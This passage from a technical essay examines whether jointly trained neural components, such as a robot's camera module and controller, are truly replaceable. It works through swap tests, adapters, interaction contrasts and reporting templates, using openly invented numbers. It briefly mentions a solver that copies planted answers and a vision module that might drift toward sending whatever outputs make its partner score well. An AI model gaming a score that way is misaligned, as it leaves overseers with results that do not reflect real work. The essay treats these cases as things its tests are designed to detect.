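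Experimenters can check that a closely fitted pair still divides the work by giving the receiver information the sender never had. In Bagheri's small arithmetic task, the sender received two numbers, s and r₁, and computed m = (s + r₁) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by four. The receiver then got a third number, r₂, and had to produce (m + r₂) mod 4. Without r₂, the sender could guess the answer only 25% of the time, so its message could not have contained the answer. When receivers' own input was corrupted, messages from other networks restored 84% of the lost performance, compared with 5% for deliberately corrupted messages. The receivers were therefore doing their share of the computation.

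These networks shared a contract, but the same design would also work for a pair with a private code. With the robot, engineers could wait until the camera module had sent its report before naming one of four bins for the object.

If a failure persists through all these checks, engineers have to replace the two components together. This result doesn't show whether the components still have separate jobs.

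### Replaceable, doing its job, and shaped toward one outcome

The two arguments fail to distinguish three claims. The first, that a component is replaceable, is about its relation to a set of donors. The second, that the component does its assigned job, is about its behaviour. The third, that the whole system was shaped toward one outcome, is about how people trained or selected it.

*Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, also treats replaceability, limited dependence between modules and specialised function as different properties, and says modularity has no agreed definition because there are so many of them. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) sets a stricter standard than any swap test. It requires the learned mechanisms to be algorithmically independent, which roughly means that a description of one doesn't help describe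 another. The corrections that training makes to the mechanisms must also be independent in this sense. A jointly trained robot could pass every swap test and still fail this standard, because the corrections to both networks depend on the same grasping score.

The table gives four possible cases.

| Component | Replaceable? | Does its assigned job? | Whole shaped toward one outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
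| Camera module that trained separately | Yes | Yes | No |
| Camera module from joint training with a strong penalty for position error | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera module with a private code | Not without an adapter | It finds objects, but reports them in its own code | Yes |
| Solver that copies planted answers | Yes, by any solver that copies | No | Yes |

Choosing the best combination of parts can shape a whole system toward one score, as joint training does. Suppose a warehouse can choose among three camera modules and three controllers for its robot, all of which follow the contract. The baseline is 50 parcels an hour, to which the camera modules add 0, 4 or 8 and the controllers add 0, 5 or 10. These contributions add up, so the interaction contrast is zero for every choice of parts. The manager tests all nine combinations and keeps the fastest, which handles 68 parcels an hour, compared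 with an average of 59. Replacing either part with the next best lowers the rate by only 4 or 5 parcels an hour.

Every part is a drop-in replacement for the next one up at a tolerance of 5, but the manager chose the assembly by a single score, its speed. If the manager repeats the choice whenever new parts come out, the robot will keep getting faster, but the procedure doesn't prevent it from getting worse at something the score leaves out, such as avoiding breakages.

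Developers already choose language models in much the same way. Chen and colleagues' search method can rate a model for a role by combining an estimate of how well it did that job with the score of the whole system. Xie, He and colleagues (*Which Model for Which Role?*, 2026) evaluate complete assignments of models to roles, with up to 1,681 possible assignments in one system. Their search finds most of the best trade-offs between quality and cost for about 30% of the cost of testing every assignment. Neither search changes any model's parameters, so each model remains as easy to remove as before.

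A component trained for one outcome may still be replaceable later. Jiang and colleagues point out that developers can freeze an agent that learned from the results of its tool calls, then offer it as a tool to other agents.

Replaceability therefore doesn't show whether a system pursues one goal. Drexler's proposal for AI services relies partly on testing components separately, and successful swaps support that part. They don't show that the services lack a common direction once someone has combined them and selected the combination for its results. Selecting a system for its score also doesn't show that the system pursues that score in any strong sense. To test that, experimenters would have to obstruct the outcome and see whether the system finds new ways to reach it.

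### All the tests on one robot

Cao and colleagues suggest that a vision module trained jointly with a controller could drift from estimating positions to sending whatever coordinates make that controller succeed. They did not test this. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

Engineers have trained the robot twice, producing camera modules C₁ and C₂ and controllers K₁ and K₂. They also have C₀ and K₀, which were trained separately on measured positions. The tolerance is 5 points. Every combination attempts the same 400 grasps, 300 with dry objects and 100 with slippery ones.

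| Combination (invented results) | All objects | Dry | Slippery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs, average | 89% | 91% | 83% |
| Mixed pairs, no adapter, average | 32% | 36% | 20% |
| Mixed pairs, affine adapters, average | 77% | 89% | 41% |
| C₀ with K₁, affine adapter | 79% | 91% | 43% |
| C₁ with K₀, affine adapter | 82% | 90% | 58% |
| C₀ with K₀ | 83% | 90% | 62% |
| C₀ with K₁ after retraining K₁ | 86% | 88% | 80% |
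| Reports replayed from other images | 4% | 4% | 4% |

The engineers start with the control tests. Retesting an original pair changes its score by 1 point. Success falls to 4% when the controllers receive replayed reports, so the controllers do need the camera modules. After correction for any private code, all three camera modules locate objects to within 4 mm, so no donor is weak at locating them.

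The original pairs score 90% and 88%, and the mixed pairs score 31% and 33%. The interaction contrast D is 114 points, and D/2, the average gap between original and mixed pairs, is 57. With affine adapters, the mixed pairs score 78% and 76%, and the original pairs' scores do not change. D/2 falls to 12 points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 16. A linear private code therefore accounts for about 45 of the 57 points.

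Most of the remaining gap comes from slippery objects, where it is 42 points, compared with 2 points on dry ones. If only 1% of the test objects had been slippery, the overall gap would have been 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 42 = 2.4 points, and the mixed pairs would have seemed to pass.

To find the cause, the engineers place a slippery mug and a dry one at the same position. A probe tells the mugs apart 96% of the time from C₁'s reports, but does no better than chance from the measured positions. When the engineers swap the two reports, K₁ grips the slippery mug lightly and usually drops it. K₁ therefore uses information that the contract doesn't mention.

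The components that trained on the contract help locate the dependence. C₁ works about as well with K₀ as C₀ does, so it sends what the contract requires, though in its own code. C₀ with K₁ scores 11 points lower than the original pair of C₁ and K₁, because C₀ doesn't send the signal about slippery objects. When the engineers retrain K₁ with C₀, K₁ learns to grip everything firmly and the score recovers to 86%, within the tolerance.

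So C₀ can replace C₁ only after retraining. But the two original components have distinct jobs. C₁ finds the object, and when the engineers shift the position it outputs by 5 cm, K₁ moves the hand 5 cm further. On their own, the failed plain swaps would have suggested one learned system, and the adapter results on dry objects, separate parts with different codes.

### From result patterns to diagnoses

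| Diagnosis | Plain swap | Small adapter | Check that supports the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | Fails with competent donors | Restores the score | A donor that trained on the contract also works through an adapter |
| Extra information | Fails, perhaps only on some inputs | Leaves a gap | Exchanging messages between matched cases changes the receiver's behaviour |
| Idle component | Passes | Not needed | A broken donor passes too |
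| Weak donor | Fails, but the opposite swap may help the other system | Leaves a gap | The donor does the job badly on its own, and D is near zero on a suitable scale |
| Unfamiliar inputs | Fails although the reports are accurate | May leave a gap | Practice with varied reports restores the score |
| Contract kept | Passes, even with an independently built donor | Not needed | A broken donor fails, and the component passes a role probe |

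Several diagnoses can apply at once, as with the robot. The adapter column also needs the untrained-donor control from the section on stitching, because even random noise can be stitched successfully if it forms separate clusters. A component that seems idle on easy inputs can be essential on hard ones, so the broken donor has to be tested on both.

Even when every swap passes and the broken donor fails, a role probe is still needed, because the solver that copies planted answers would produce the same results.

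### The least that a claim of replaceability should report

Bagheri proposes a template for testing components against a contract. It covers the contract's version, what the messages mean, which donors and receivers were tested, the pass criteria, and any failures. A direct exchange that fails still counts as a failure, even if an adapter later makes it work. The template is only an illustration so far, but that rule is worth adopting because it distinguishes drop-in replacement from replacement through an adapter.

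A claim about jointly trained components should include the tolerance and at least the following. The last column uses the invented results for the robot's camera module.

| Item | What to report | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | How many, where they came from and what they share with the original | C₂ from a second joint run; C₀ trained on measured positions; all have the same network design |
| Controls | A repeated run, a broken donor and each donor's ability to do the job alone | 1-point change; 4% success; position errors within 4 mm |
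| Interaction contrast | Its size and scale, with an interval and the sources of uncertainty it covers | D/2 of 57 points without adapters (53 to 61) and 12 with them (8 to 16); covers chance in the grasps only |
| Adapter and retraining | The kind and size of the adapter, and which other parts changed | Affine, with 12 numbers; retraining of K₁ for C₀ |
| Inputs | The number of cases and the score for each important group, and what the test left out | 300 dry and 100 slippery objects; none transparent or moving |

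The interval needs particular care. For each grasp, an engineer can add the results of the two original pairs, subtract those of the two mixed pairs, and call the answer d. The average of d is D, and a rough 95% interval is

D ± 1.96 · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of grasps. This interval covers only the choice of grasps. To cover differences between training runs as well, the engineers need several separate pairs of runs and an interval based on how much D varies between them.

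All this testing takes a lot of resources, and some of it may be avoidable. Qin and colleagues tried a rule that relied on a controller's stand-alone score when the result was clear and ran the full system only in close cases. The rule made the right decision on 39 of 48 updates, compared with 36 for testing the full system every time, and used half the resources. But it would be unsafe for jointly trained components like the robot's, because stand-alone scores don't reveal private codes.

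With the table filled in, the claim about the robot is that, at a tolerance of 5 points, C₀ can replace C₁ for opaque objects that stay still if engineers retrain K₁.
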